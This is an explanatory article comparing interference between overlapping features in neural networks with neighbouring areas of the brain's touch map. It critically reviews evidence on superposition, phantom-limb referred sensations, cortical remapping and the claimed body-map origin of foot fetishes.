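# Interference between neighbouring features as a source of unintended learned associations

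## What are neighbouring features, and how could they interfere?

A feature is a property of the input that a brain or an artificial neural network represents, such as touch on the thumb or text in French. Interference is the effect that one feature's activity or training has on another because their representations overlap. Neuroscientists have used the idea to explain why some amputees feel a touch on the face as a touch on the missing hand. Researchers who study language models have used it to explain why changing one behaviour sometimes alters another. Researchers in both fields suspect that two unrelated things can become linked merely because their representations lie close together. The link is an unintended association if it comes from learning about one of the two, lasts, and was not intended by anyone.

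Whether this happens depends a good deal on what "close together" means.

### Features as directions

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units, or neurons, each of which holds a number while the network processes an input. The numbers in one layer form a vector, or arrow, in a space with one dimension for each neuron in the layer. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), whose *Toy Models of Superposition* gave the field much of its present vocabulary, treated each feature as a direction in that space. They treated the state of the layer as the sum of the directions of all the features present, each multiplied by the feature's strength. The definition of a feature is less settled. They considered three: any function of the input, a property that humans can understand, and a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They tentatively preferred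 the third.

The dot product compares two directions, drawn as arrows, by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. Dividing it by the lengths of both arrows gives the cosine similarity, which runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (a right angle, or "orthogonal") to −1 (opposite directions). *Directional Statistics on Circles and Spheres* (2026) gives an example with three arrows from the origin: A ends at (1, 0), B at (0.8, 0.6) and C at (0, 1). The dot product of A and B is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8, which corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees, and the dot product of A and C is 0. Making B five times as long raises its dot product with A to 4 but leaves their cosine similarity at 0.8.

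Suppose the arrows are feature directions and only feature A is present, at strength 1. If a later part of the network detects B by taking the dot product with B's direction, it gets 0.8, even though B is absent. A detector for C gets 0.

In an artificial network, neighbouring features are features whose directions have a cosine clearly different from zero. Judging what counts as clearly different requires a baseline. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so two random directions are nearly orthogonal. In *Representational Capacity*, Guha (2026) measured the cosines between token embeddings, the vectors that a language model assigns to words and word fragments, in dozens of open models. In one group of models, nearly all pairs had cosines close to zero, and a rough cut-off for incidental similarity (the mean plus two standard deviations) was about 0.09 or less for most models.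 In the other group, the cut-off was above 0.2 and the average cosine was well away from zero. A cosine of 0.15 would therefore stand out in the first group but not in the second. Guha only hypothesises that the cut-off applies to features as well as embeddings.

### Sharing space

A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so a plane has two. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap, a trade-off that is worthwhile when few features are present at once. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, define it by two conditions. Every feature in the set must have a non-zero dot product with at least one other, and some decoder, a procedure that reads feature values back from the layer's state, must recover all of them to within a stated error.

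The second condition is easy to forget. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives an example in which three features are represented by arrows of length one in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other, so that each pair has a dot product of −0.5. When one feature is present at strength 1, its detector gets 1 and the other two get −0.5. A ReLU, a standard operation that turns negative numbers into zero, removes both errors, so recovery is exact despite the overlap. But when all three features are present equally, the arrows cancel and the layer's state is the same as for an empty input, so no decoder can tell the two apart.

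A feature's capacity is the share of a dimension that it has to itself. When all directions have length one, capacity is 1 divided by the sum of the feature's squared dot products with every direction, including its own. In the same example, each of the three features has a capacity of 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds, so together they use up the plane's two dimensions.

A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows an image-classifier neuron that responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Such neurons are not direct evidence of interference. If two features lie on separate neurons and we rotate both directions by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, so the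 features need not leak into each other. Shi and colleagues use this case to argue for definitions based on directions instead of neurons. They also describe models in which random starting values made neurons polysemantic even though every feature could have had its own dimension.

In a real network, nobody knows the feature directions beforehand, so researchers usually estimate them with a sparse autoencoder. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) describes its two parts. An encoder turns the layer's state into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the state by adding up one learned direction for each nonzero number. Tests of the quality of these estimates can be misleading. Shi and colleagues cite work in which sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard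 evaluations.

### The body map

In the brain, features can be neighbours in a more literal sense, with their areas lying side by side. The primary somatosensory cortex, a strip of the brain's surface that handles touch, contains a cortical map in which body parts have their areas in a regular order, with the toes at the top, then the leg, trunk, arm and hand, and the face further down. Body parts with a richer nerve supply have larger areas, so the hands and lips take up far more room than the back. The order differs slightly from the body's own and places the hand next to the face. From the 1930s on, the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield worked out the map by stimulating patients' brains during epilepsy surgery, and he published it as a drawing of a distorted little man, the homunculus. The drawing is tidier than his data. *A little man of some importance* replots his touch results as overlapping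 maps, and in some places the sites for four or more body parts coincide.

### Three kinds of nearness

Two features can be near each other in tissue, have overlapping activity patterns or directions, or be close in meaning. These kinds of nearness often occur together, but none guarantees another. *Obtaining and maintaining cortical hand representation* reports that, in the hand area, neighbouring fingers have patches that are closer together and activity patterns that overlap more than those of non-neighbouring fingers.

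Cells that are close together in the brain do not always respond similarly. In the visual cortex of rodents, cells that prefer edges at different angles are intermixed. *Interneuron and glial mechanisms underlying V1 orientation map dynamics* contrasts this arrangement with the smooth maps of cats and monkeys. The mixing is not complete. In *Spatial clustering of tuning in mouse primary visual cortex*, Ringach, Mineault and colleagues (2016) found that the similarity of cells' preferences falls with distance, though only weakly. Neighbouring cells can also represent unrelated things, as in the earlier example of the hand and the face.

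Distance in the brain does not keep representations separate. In *Beyond body maps*, Muret, Root and colleagues (2022) scanned 22 volunteers while they moved their feet, a hand or their lips. The foot area as a whole became active only for the feet. Yet the fine pattern of activity inside it differed reliably between hand and lip movements, so information about the hand reaches well beyond the hand's own area. Muret and colleagues leave open whether the brain uses this information. The scanner also pools many thousands of cells at each point, so it cannot show whether the same cells are active for movements of different body parts.

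The overlap between two features also doesn't always match how similar their meanings are. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) compared each pair of features in two small language models by the cosine between their directions, as estimated by a sparse autoencoder, and by the similarity of short written descriptions of what each feature responds to. Some pairs overlapped although their descriptions had little in common. Guha gives "cat" and "dog" as an example of words with related meanings whose embeddings show only limited direct similarity. Each may lean more towards a common "animal" direction than towards the other, though Guha calls this reading speculative.

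An ordinary layer of an artificial network has no counterpart to nearness in tissue. Shuffling the neurons while keeping each one's connections leaves the network's behaviour exactly the same. So only the part of the body-map analogy that concerns overlap can apply to language models.

### Three effects

The word "interference" also covers several different events.

Spurious co-activation occurs when a system responds to an absent feature because an overlapping feature is present. The 0.8 from the graph paper is an example. The response happens while the system runs, involves no learning, and ends when the overlapping feature goes away.

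A learned change can also spread to neighbouring features. In the simplest case, a single output takes a weighted sum of the layer's numbers, and training on A alone shifts those weights along A's direction. This changes the response to B by 0.8 times as much as the response to A, and leaves the response to C unchanged. Unlike spurious co-activation, the change remains after training stops.

A similar spread has been measured in people. In *Transfer of tactile perceptual learning to untrained neighboring fingers*, Dempsey-Jones, Harrar and colleagues (2015) trained 12 blindfolded volunteers to judge the orientation of fine gratings with one middle finger. Nine others took only the tests. After four days the trained finger had improved, and so had the index and ring fingers beside it and the middle finger of the other hand, whose patch lies in the opposite half of the brain. The index finger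 showed a significant gain by the third of five tests, but the ring finger showed one only by the last. Both fingers border the middle finger, on the hand and on the map, so adjacency cannot explain the difference. Dempsey-Jones and colleagues note that the middle finger works with the ring finger more than with the index finger in everyday use, so the middle and ring fingers' representations should overlap more. They suggest that the middle finger's growing representation at first took resources from the ring finger. They call this explanation tentative. The groups were small, and the researchers inferred the overlap instead of measuring it. If they are right, more overlap delayed the benefit, so overlap may not always pass on a copy of what was learned.

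In remapping, the third effect, neighbouring representations are proposed to take over a cortical area that has lost its input, for example after an amputation. The two features need not have overlapped beforehand. Ordinary training of a language model involves no such loss. Evidence about amputees therefore bears most directly on remapping, and applying it to the other two effects requires further argument.

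### The hypothesis as a chain

The claim that overlap produces unintended associations has four links, and each needs evidence of its own.

1. The two features share space. This takes an estimate of both directions, or of both activity patterns in a brain, and an overlap larger than unrelated pairs in the same system usually show.
2. Activity or learning leaks from one to the other. For activity, the test is to present A without B and measure the signal for B. For learning, it is to train on A alone and compare the response to B before and after, with a control group that trained on something else or not at all.
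3. Nothing corrects the leak. Later stages may filter it out, as the ReLU did for the three arrows, and further training on B may undo it. The measurement has to come after those corrections.
4. Behaviour changes, and it changes because of the leak. A correlation will not do here. Someone has to alter the overlap, or block the leak, and see the behaviour follow.

The third link gets the least attention, although networks can readily break it. Black and colleagues describe a hypothetical neuron that responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another that responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. When both are active, a later neuron for cars can pass its threshold while the neurons for cats, clocks and dumbbells stay below theirs, so the output is correct even though the two earlier neurons are polysemantic.

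Evidence for an early link also does not establish a later one. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels, from "some decoder can read this feature better than a guess" up to an account that predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to. A precise estimate of a direction is in the middle of that scale and does not by itself establish that the network uses the direction.

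### The rival explanation

Even when all four links hold for a pair of features, the two often share space because they are related. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) distinguish incidental from structural interference. Their example of incidental interference is between "marine biology" and "abstract algebra", which almost never appear in the same text, so a network can save space by using the same dimensions for both. Their example of structural interference is between the days of the week, which share dimensions because they have a real order and cycle.

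Structural overlap can be useful. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to compress and reconstruct records of which words occur together in Wikipedia passages. The directions for the months formed a circle, with seasonal words beside the months they tend to accompany, and "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". This is interference by the definition above, but it is also a sensible guess learned from the data, not an accident of storage.

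This makes a common kind of evidence hard to interpret. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026), pushing a model's internal state along one direction of meaning also shifted its ratings of words on other scales, in proportion to the cosine between the directions. The result fits interference through overlap, but the same cosines also closely tracked the associations that people reported in a survey. The effect may well have occurred through overlap but originated in what the concepts have in common for people. A third possibility is that overlap plays no part, for instance when the training material taught both behaviours at once.

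A case for accidental overlap requires pairs of features that overlap but are unrelated and, for comparison, pairs that are related but hardly overlap. It is hard to establish that two features are unrelated. The written descriptions that Gong and colleagues compared capture what a feature responds to, but two features with quite different descriptions may still often appear in the same texts, and a connection between them would then reflect a real pattern in the network's training data.

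## Did phantom sensations come from neighbouring areas of the brain's body map?

The hand and the face are far apart on the body but side by side on the brain's touch map, so they are a good pair for testing whether nearness in the cortex can link two body parts. Amputating a hand is something like an experiment, because it leaves the hand's patch of cortex without its usual input.

*The perception of phantom limbs* (Ramachandran and Hirstein, 1998) reports that 90 to 98 per cent of people who lose a limb still feel that it is there, and that in about three quarters of cases the phantom appears as soon as the anaesthetic wears off. Many phantoms are painful, and some amputees also have referred sensations, in which a touch elsewhere on the body produces a feeling in the missing hand. Researchers have tried to explain all of these experiences by remapping of the hand's area in the brain's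 body map. The referred sensations matter most here because they look like one feature setting off another.

### Recordings from monkeys

*The functional significance of cortical reorganization* (Taub, Uswatte and Mark, 2014) describes the two monkey experiments behind the idea. In the first, published in 1984, Michael Merzenich and colleagues amputated either the middle finger or both the middle and index fingers. Two to eight months later, they lowered fine electrodes into the hand area of the cortex to see which parts of the hand made the cells respond. The remaining fingers now activated most of the area that the missing ones used to activate. The change seemed to reach no more than about 2 mm past the old border.

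In 1991 Tim Pons and colleagues reported a change in the map that exceeded that limit. Their monkeys still had their arms, but twelve years earlier Taub's laboratory had cut the nerve roots that carry sensation from the fingers, palm, arm and neck. When the researchers touched the animals' faces, cells responded throughout the former arm area, over a distance of 10 to 14 mm. The lower face borders the hand on the monkey's map, so it looked as if the face's representation, the nearest with working nerves, had expanded into the arm area.

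### Touch on the face, felt in the hand

The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran drew a prediction from this. If input from the face reaches cells that used to serve the arm, and the rest of the brain still treats their activity as coming from the arm, a person should feel a touch on the face as a touch on the missing arm. Ramachandran, Rogers-Ramachandran and Stewart (1992), in *Perceptual correlates of massive cortical reorganization*, tested two people who had lost an arm and one who had lost a finger. According to BTPM (2011), a public broadcaster, Ramachandran blindfolded his patients during such tests.

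The points that produced a feeling in the phantom limb fell into two clusters, one on the missing limb's side of the face and one around the line of amputation. Each point corresponded to a particular spot on the phantom, most often on the fingers. The kind of sensation also matched. When a drop of warm water trickled down the face, the patient felt warm water trickling down the phantom hand.

Adjacency looked like the cause because it explained both clusters. The hand's area in the brain's map lies between the area for the face and the area for the upper arm and shoulder. (Ramachandran later applied the same reasoning to the feet and the genitals.) But the cluster around the stump has a simpler explanation, which is that nerves severed in the amputation can regrow into nearby skin, so a touch there may stimulate fibres that once served the hand. Amoruso, Terhune and colleagues (2023), in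 *Reassessing referral of touch following peripheral deafferentation*, give this as the accepted account of sensations from the stump. That leaves sensations from the face as the main evidence for an effect of neighbouring areas in the cortex.

### Map changes and pain

If remapping produces phantom experiences, people with more remapping should have more of them. *Phantom-limb pain as a perceptual correlate of cortical reorganization following arm amputation* (Flor, Elbert and colleagues, 1995) tested this prediction. The researchers interviewed 65 amputees by telephone and chose 13 who differed widely in their phantom pain. A device pressed lightly on the thumb and little finger of each person's intact hand and on both sides of the lower lip or chin, a thousand times at each place, while 37 magnetic sensors beside the head recorded the brain's response. The researchers used these recordings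 to calculate where in the cortex the response to each touch was centred.

A missing hand can't be touched, so the researchers estimated its position in the brain's map by mirroring the intact hand's position onto the other half of the brain. They measured remapping by how much closer the lip's centre was to the hand's position on the affected side of the brain than on the other side.

The average shift was 2.05 cm in the eight people with phantom pain and 0.43 cm in the five without. The correlation between the shift and the intensity of pain was very high, at 0.93. The sample was small, and choosing people whose pain varies widely can raise a correlation above its level among amputees in general. But in their review *Brain (re)organisation following amputation* (2020), Makin and Flor, who have favoured opposing accounts, cite several later studies that found the link again.

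The same data gave much less support to the explanation of referred touch. Four of Flor's 13 participants felt touches on the face in their phantom limb, but whether a participant felt this was unrelated to the size of the shift. According to Makin and Flor, nobody has established such a relation for any painless phantom sensation.

The lips' area also probably did not reach the hand's area. In one dataset that Makin and Flor present, the centre of the lips' area was on average 8 mm nearer to the hand's area on the affected side. In people with two hands, the two areas are 63 mm apart, so a shift of that size stays well within the face's area. Flor and colleagues had measured shifts of more than 3 cm in two people, so findings on how large the effect can be differ between studies.

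Even for pain, it is unclear whether changes in the brain's map are a cause or a result. Amputees with more chronic pain also show more activity in the hand's area when they try to move the phantom, which suggests that the surviving hand representation plays a role. Some patients get relief from watching their intact hand in a mirror as though it were the missing one. Their lip responses then move back towards the normal position, but the relief could have caused that shift as easily as resulted from it. *Ipsilateral inhibitory rTMS restores interhemispheric motor cortex balance* (2026) has a similar limitation. It describes two amputees whose enlarged motor maps of the remaining limb became more normal as magnetic stimulation of the brain reduced their pain. The researchers favour the older remapping account, but they mapped movement, not touch.

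### The wrong neighbours

If adjacency in the cortex causes referred sensations, they should come from adjacent areas. In *Referred phantom sensations and cortical reorganization after spinal cord injury in humans*, Moore, Stern and colleagues (2000) examined 12 people with chest-level spinal cord injuries, of whom nine had phantom sensations and two had referred ones. Contrary to this prediction, in both people with referred sensations, the places that produced them were not adjacent on the body or, as far as the standard map predicts, in the cortex.

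When certain patches of the forearm were touched, one of the two people also felt it in the chest. In a brain scanner, touching those patches activated both the forearm's area and the chest's area, with at least 1.6 cm of unresponsive cortex in between. Touching other parts of the forearm, or the palm, activated only the forearm's area. This is only one person, but the chest's area responded only to touches that were also felt in the chest, which is good evidence that the activity and the sensation go together. Because the cortex in between did not respond, the result is poor evidence for a spread across the surface of the cortex. Moore and colleagues suggest that the rearrangement happened lower down, in the structures that relay touch to the cortex. Neighbouring areas within those structures might still play a part.

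Amoruso and colleagues cite other cases that don't fit well with an explanation based on neighbouring areas of the brain's body map. Researchers who tested more of the body evoked sensations in phantom hands by stimulating the feet, trunk and neck, sometimes on the side opposite the missing hand.

Another difficulty is that the lips are not the hand's immediate neighbour on the human map, although the best-known referred sensations come from the lower face. Researchers looking for remapping in amputees had measured the lips because the lower face is next to the hand on the monkey map. Root, Muret and colleagues (2022), in *Complex pattern of facial remapping in somatosensory cortex*, tested whether humans have the same layout by scanning 22 people with two hands, 17 amputees and 21 people born with one hand as they moved the forehead, nose, lips or tongue. In all three groups, the forehead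 was nearest to the hand, followed by the nose, the lips and the tongue.

In the amputees' brain maps, neither the lip area nor the forehead area had moved detectably closer to the missing hand's area. If anything, the forehead area covered less of the hand area than in people with two hands, whereas a takeover would have made it cover more. The result for the lips is somewhat uncertain, because one of the two measures was too imprecise to favour either a shift or no shift.

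People born with one hand did have an altered map, but the changes did not depend on which body parts were neighbours in it. Their lips and tongue activated more of the missing hand's area, while the forehead had shifted away from it. *Global remapping of the sensory homunculus emerges early in childhood development* (2026) also reports stronger activity in this area in people born without a hand, averaged over movements of the feet, legs, torso, arm and lower face. One hypothesis is that a body part takes over more of the area if people use it to do the missing hand's work. Root and colleagues note that this still needs testing.

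### Was the input already there?

Ramachandran and colleagues doubted that the face had grown new connections into the hand's area, because one of their patients had lost an arm only four weeks earlier. They suggested that the face may always send some input to the hand's area, in everyone, and that signals from the hand normally suppress it. Losing the hand would then lift the suppression, a process neuroscientists call unmasking. A later case made this explanation more plausible. *Acute plasticity in the human somatosensory cortex following amputation* (Borsook, Becerra and colleagues, 1998) describes a patient who felt touches on the face at distinct points on the phantom less than 24 hours after the amputation.

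In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) extend this into a general case against takeover, based partly on timing. In one of the Merzenich experiments, the researchers cut the nerve that serves the palm side of the thumb, index and middle fingers. Immediately afterwards, touching the back of the hand activated much of the vacated area. The responses became more precise and orderly over the following months, but most of the spread had happened on the first day.

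The way researchers draw maps can also make a takeover appear. They usually assign each spot of cortex to whichever body part activates it most, a procedure known as "winner takes all". Suppose a spot responds with strength 10 to the index finger, 3 to the middle finger and 2 to the thumb. The map assigns it to the index finger. If the index finger is amputated, the middle finger produces the strongest remaining response, so the map shows a takeover even though the response to the middle finger is still 3.

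Makin and Krakauer describe a test of this in people. Researchers numbed an index finger with an injection and used a high-resolution scanner to map the hand's area in the brain, comparing only the four fingers that still had feeling. The thumb and middle finger seemed to have taken over the index finger's area. The researchers then made the same map from a scan taken before the injection, again leaving out the index finger. The result was statistically the same, even though the finger had not yet been numbed.

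This explains the finger experiments better than it explains Pons's monkeys. Neighbouring fingers already share much of their cortex. But signals from the hand and the face travel to the cortex by separate routes, and very few nerve fibres cross the border between their areas. So when input from the face appeared throughout the hand's area, it looked like something new.

Makin and Krakauer respond by citing experiments on monkeys with remapped cortex, in which the hand's area had come to respond to the face. These responses disappeared when researchers switched off the cuneate nucleus, a relay station in the brainstem that normally passes on touch from the hand. They remained when researchers switched off the face's own area of cortex. So the signals were joining the hand's old pathway below the cortex, rather than crossing from one patch of cortex to the next. The responses were also much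 weaker than those in the face's own area. Makin and Krakauer add that in people with two hands, the hand's area already carries some information about different parts of the face, much as Muret and colleagues found information about the hand inside the foot's area.

There is little sign that the extra input is useful. People who have lost a finger do not detect lighter touches or finer detail with the fingers beside the gap, although they should if those fingers had gained working cortex.

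### Reports under suggestion

Unmasking would explain how a touch on the face could be felt in the hand. Amoruso and colleagues asked whether reports of this are reliable. The phenomenon is famous, and a patient who hears the same question after every touch can guess what the experimenter hopes to hear. A blindfold does not prevent this, because patients can still feel the touch on their face.

The researchers tested 18 people who had lost an arm or hand, 19 who were born with one hand and 22 with two hands. They taped small vibrating motors to ten places on the body, five of them on the face. They could not remove participants' expectations, so they tried to make them equal by telling everyone that some vibrations would stimulate a newly discovered kind of nerve fibre, which could produce a second sensation, usually in the hands. The colours of the circles shown to participants meant nothing,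 but participants were told that red announced a vibration likely to do this and grey one that was unlikely to. The experimenter left the room, and in up to 120 trials the participants used foot pedals to report whether they had felt one sensation or more, and in which hand.

All three groups reported referred sensations at similar rates. The data favoured no difference between amputees and each of the other two groups by about three to one. Participants reported more of these sensations after the red circle, so suggestion had an effect. Even people born with one hand reported sensations in the missing hand, which Amoruso and colleagues take as a sign that some participants were simply complying.

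The results for the face are less clear-cut. Among the ten amputees who reported any referred sensation from the face, more of the reports concerned the phantom hand than the intact one, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058). The other groups showed no such imbalance. The difference between the groups was not significant, but with only nine or ten people in each, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. One amputee showed the classic pattern of sensations from the face. That person's brain activity patterns for the face and the phantom thumb were no more alike than other people's, though the scans were taken during movements, not during the touches that produce referred sensations.

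The experiment shows that suggestion can produce reports like these in people who have had no amputation, but not that it produced the original ones. Participants could report only which hand they felt something in, so we don't know whether expectation would also produce point-by-point maps on the phantom, or a feeling of warmth from a warm drop. The researchers also encouraged everyone to expect sensations, which may have raised the reporting rates in all groups enough to hide a modest real effect in a few amputees.

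### Three people scanned before and after

Nearly all the human studies compared amputees with other people, or one side of an amputee's brain with the other. Neither comparison shows what the person's map was like before the amputation. Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025), in *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, scanned three adults twice before they had an arm amputated, and again three and six months afterwards. They also scanned one of the three after a year and a half and another after five years. To show how much a map varies without an amputation, they scanned sixteen people with two hands repeatedly over six months.

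In the scanner, participants tapped single fingers, pursed their lips and flexed their toes. After the operation they tried to tap the phantom fingers, which all three could feel moving. Trying to move the phantom activated the hand's area, but imagining the movement did not.

The hand's map hardly changed after amputation. Six months later, the fine pattern of activity for each phantom finger correlated at 0.68 to 0.91 with the pattern for the real finger. A program that had learned to tell the fingers apart from the early scans could still do so from the latest ones, with 67 to 90 per cent accuracy. The fingers became slightly less distinct, which could reflect ordinary variation over such long intervals. The lips' activity did not move towards the hand's area, and the amount of lip activity there was within the normal range at the last scan. Results were similar in 26 people who had lost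 an arm an average of 23.5 years earlier, so a slow takeover of the hand's area over decades also seems unlikely.

A stable hand map is compatible with the remapping account of referred touch. That account requires the hand's area to still represent the hand, because otherwise a touch on the face would feel like a touch on the face even if its signals reached that area. The stable map does weaken Ramachandran's further idea that people feel a phantom at all because of input from neighbouring areas, since a surviving representation of the hand would be enough to produce one. The lip finding, however, counts against a takeover. It rules out a large change in three people, but comparing one person with sixteen controls cannot rule out a small one.

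Ben Godde, a neuroscientist not involved in the study, raised several objections in a news report on the findings, *Adult human cortex does not reorganize after amputation* (Askham, 2025). One was that the participants' limbs were already damaged, so they may have lost some sensation, and their maps may have changed, before the first scan. Schone and colleagues can partly answer this objection because the hand's activity was normal before the operation, although one participant had impaired control of the hand and less distinct finger patterns.

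Godde's other main objection is that Schone and colleagues mapped the cortex using movement, whereas Merzenich and Pons used touch. During movement, the brain's motor system also sends signals to the touch area, and a map that depends on those signals could stay the same while the map for touch changed. "It's not evidence that there's no plasticity," he said. Tamar Makin, who led the study, replied that moving the lips also stimulates their touch receptors, and that the lips' map had not shifted. Her answer is reasonable for the lips but doesn't cover the phantom hand, which has no receptors to stimulate, and Makin accepts that other aspects of the representation may have changed.

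They also define reorganisation differently. Godde accepts that losing input unmasks existing connections, but counts the resulting change in the cells' responses as a form of reorganisation. Makin and Krakauer use the word only when an area receives a new kind of input, does something new with it and thereby affects behaviour.

Touch maps in adults can change after an injury. In *Cutting a nerve of the hand alters the organization of digit maps*, Weber, Marshall and colleagues (2026) scanned the brains of 21 people with surgically repaired hand nerves and 30 healthy people while vibrating their fingertips. The fingers' activity patterns were as distinct overall in the patients as in the healthy people, but the usual arrangement, in which neighbouring fingers have the most similar patterns, was distorted. Weber and colleagues think this was probably because regrowing nerve fibres had reached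 the wrong places in the hand and were sending scrambled input to a largely stable cortex. They could not link the altered maps to any loss of function. The map of the patients' uninjured hand was also less typical than in healthy people, which misrouted fibres don't readily explain.

### Overlap without learning

The evidence supports unmasking better than takeover, and unmasking implies that representations normally overlap. Even before any injury, a finger's area responds weakly to the fingers beside it, and the hand's area may receive a little input from the face. The first link of the four-link chain is well supported for fingers and less so for the hand and face. The suppression that Ramachandran and colleagues proposed belongs to the third link, because it would normally correct the leak and amputation would remove it.

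None of this requires a person to have learned a connection between the face and the hand. A sensation that appears within a day of an operation, from input that already existed, is closer to spurious co-activation than to an unintended learned association. It may last for years, but that is because the hand's input is gone, not because experience has linked the two body parts.

Experience can still strengthen an overlap that already exists. Makin and Krakauer describe mice in which a stroke had destroyed the patch of cortex for one whisker. Some cells in the neighbouring patches had already responded to that whisker before the stroke. Their responses grew stronger only after researchers plucked out all the other whiskers, forcing the mice to rely on the remaining one. No additional cells began to respond to it, and the experiment gave no evidence that the mice confused one whisker with another.

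To show that neighbouring areas have become associated, researchers would have to leave the sensory input intact and vary how often the two body parts are stimulated at the same time. Experiments that bind two of a monkey's fingers together come much closer to this than amputation does.

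## Does the body map explain why feet can become erotic?

A foot fetish, a strong sexual interest in feet, is the best-known attachment that people have attributed to neighbouring areas of the brain. In Penfield's drawing of the touch map, the genitals lie just below the toes, on the inner surface of the brain where its two halves face each other. Feet and genitals are not close together on the body, so their adjacency in the brain is a tempting explanation for any link between them.

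### From phantom feet to fetishes

The idea grew out of Ramachandran's explanation of why amputees feel touches on the face in a missing hand. If neighbouring areas of the body map cause such sensations, people who have lost a leg should sometimes feel touches on the genitals in the missing foot. Ramachandran and Hirstein report two leg amputees who had sensations in the phantom foot during sex. One of them, a 60-year-old engineer, found the sensations erotic and said that his orgasm was "much bigger than it used to be". *Phantom lower limb as a perceptual marker of neural plasticity* (Aglioti, Bonazzi and Cortese, 1994) describes three more leg amputees who felt something in the phantom when sex stimulated the genitals or defecation stimulated the rectum and anus.

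In a parenthetical sentence, Ramachandran and Hirstein wonder whether foot fetishes in other people come from similar accidental "cross wiring". They find this at least more plausible than Freud's view that the foot attracts because it resembles a penis. Medical Xpress' *The neuroscience of erogenous zones* (2013) summarises Ramachandran's broader theory that body parts are erogenous if their areas lie next to the genitals' area in a brain map, because touching them causes sensation to "leak" across.

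The amputees' experiences fall well short of explaining a foot fetish. The amputees felt genital touch in the missing foot. Signals would have to leak the other way, from the brain's foot area to its genital area, for touch on the foot to feel erotic. Their foot area had also lost its normal input, which on Ramachandran's account is why signals from the genital area could be felt there. The engineer was having sex at the time, so the pleasure may have come from the genitals as usual and only been felt in the wrong place. Even if touch on a person's own foot did cause a leak, that person would still have to learn from it to desire other people's feet.

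### A wrong address

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander suggested another mechanism in *What Can Fetish Research Tell Us About AI?*, a 2023 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten. It compares the training of AI systems with evolution, which had to shape human desire without any means of stating its goal directly, and treats fetishes as cases of learning the wrong lesson. Genes cannot contain a concept such as "woman", which a child learns later, so they have to specify the object of desire indirectly. Alexander imagines that the genome holds an "address" for the genitals and an instruction to direct sexual urges there. If the address is slightly wrong, it points to the feet instead. He labels this and his other examples "zero-evidence just-so-story speculations".

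In Ramachandran's theory, activity in the foot's area spills into the genitals' area, which makes it a case of interference. In Alexander's theory, the foot's area receives a role during development that was meant for the genitals' area. This isn't interference, because no activity has to spill over and the two areas need not overlap.

If ordinary anatomy causes a leak, most people should find touch on their feet at least faintly erotic, whereas an addressing error could affect only a few people. Neither idea easily explains attraction to someone else's feet, because the touch map represents one's own body.

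Alexander's explanations for other fetishes don't involve the layout of the brain. He suggests, for instance, that latex appeals because it resembles very smooth skin, and that spanking resembles sex in its rhythm and in the strong emotions it causes. If he is right, these fetishes come from real similarities and not from where the brain happens to store things.

### Where are the genitals on the map?

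Both mechanisms require the genitals to be next to the feet on the body map, but Penfield had little evidence that they are. *The cortical sensory representation of genitalia in women and men* (Cazala, Vienney and Stoléru, 2015) reports that only three of his 400 patients felt a genital sensation when he stimulated the cortex. The sites were about 1 cm behind the area for the upper leg and lower trunk. Stimulating the inner surface, where the drawing puts the genitals, produced no genital sensations. Penfield had written earlier that his evidence was "not sufficient for conclusion". Embarrassment may also have kept some patients from reporting genital sensations.

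Cazala and colleagues reviewed 23 later studies and found that the reported location of the genitals in the body map depended largely on the method. Most researchers who stimulated the genital nerves and recorded the brain's electrical or magnetic responses placed the genitals on the inner surface, as in the drawing, though several of them assumed this location more than they measured it. Most of those who used brain scanners found the genitals further out, on the upper surface. A few studies found both sites, and Cazala and colleagues tentatively conclude that both exist. They considered whether the outer site handles fine touch and the inner one pleasure, but some of the scanning results didn't fit this idea.

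*Single subject and group whole-brain fMRI mapping of male genital sensation* (Luijten, Groenendijk and colleagues, 2020) gave a clearer picture by using a more powerful scanner, with a magnetic field of 7 tesla. The study analysed scans of 13 men, taken while an experimenter brushed the shaft of the penis or the inner side of a foot. The area for the penis was consistently to the side of the area for the foot, in the part of the map that serves the groin. Their centres were about 27 mm apart along the surface of the cortex, and the two areas overlapped slightly. Brushing the penis also activated a spot deep between the two halves of the brain, but Luijten and colleagues place it in the cingulate cortex, outside the touch map. This activity might explain why earlier researchers thought the genitals were mapped there.

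So there is some overlap, and it may have effects. Luijten and colleagues suggest it could help explain why stimulating a nerve that serves the foot calms an overactive bladder, as stimulating a genital nerve also does. But calming the bladder is very different from producing sexual desire.

If the genitals are at the outer position, in the groin's part of the map, the leg and the lower trunk are at least as close to them as the feet, and a small error could just as well make the thigh or the belly erotic. This also undermines Alexander's joking claim that the genitals are at the very end of the map, with no body part on their other side to become a second common fetish.

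The nipples are a better candidate for a link through overlap. They are far from the genitals on the body, yet many people find touch there arousing. Cazala and colleagues describe a study of 11 women in which stimulating the nipple activated the same region of the brain as stimulating the clitoris, vagina or cervix. But Cazala and colleagues suspect that the genital responses were in a part of that region concerned with movement. The shared activity could also result from both kinds of touch being erotic, rather than explain why they are.

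### Do people find touch on their feet erotic?

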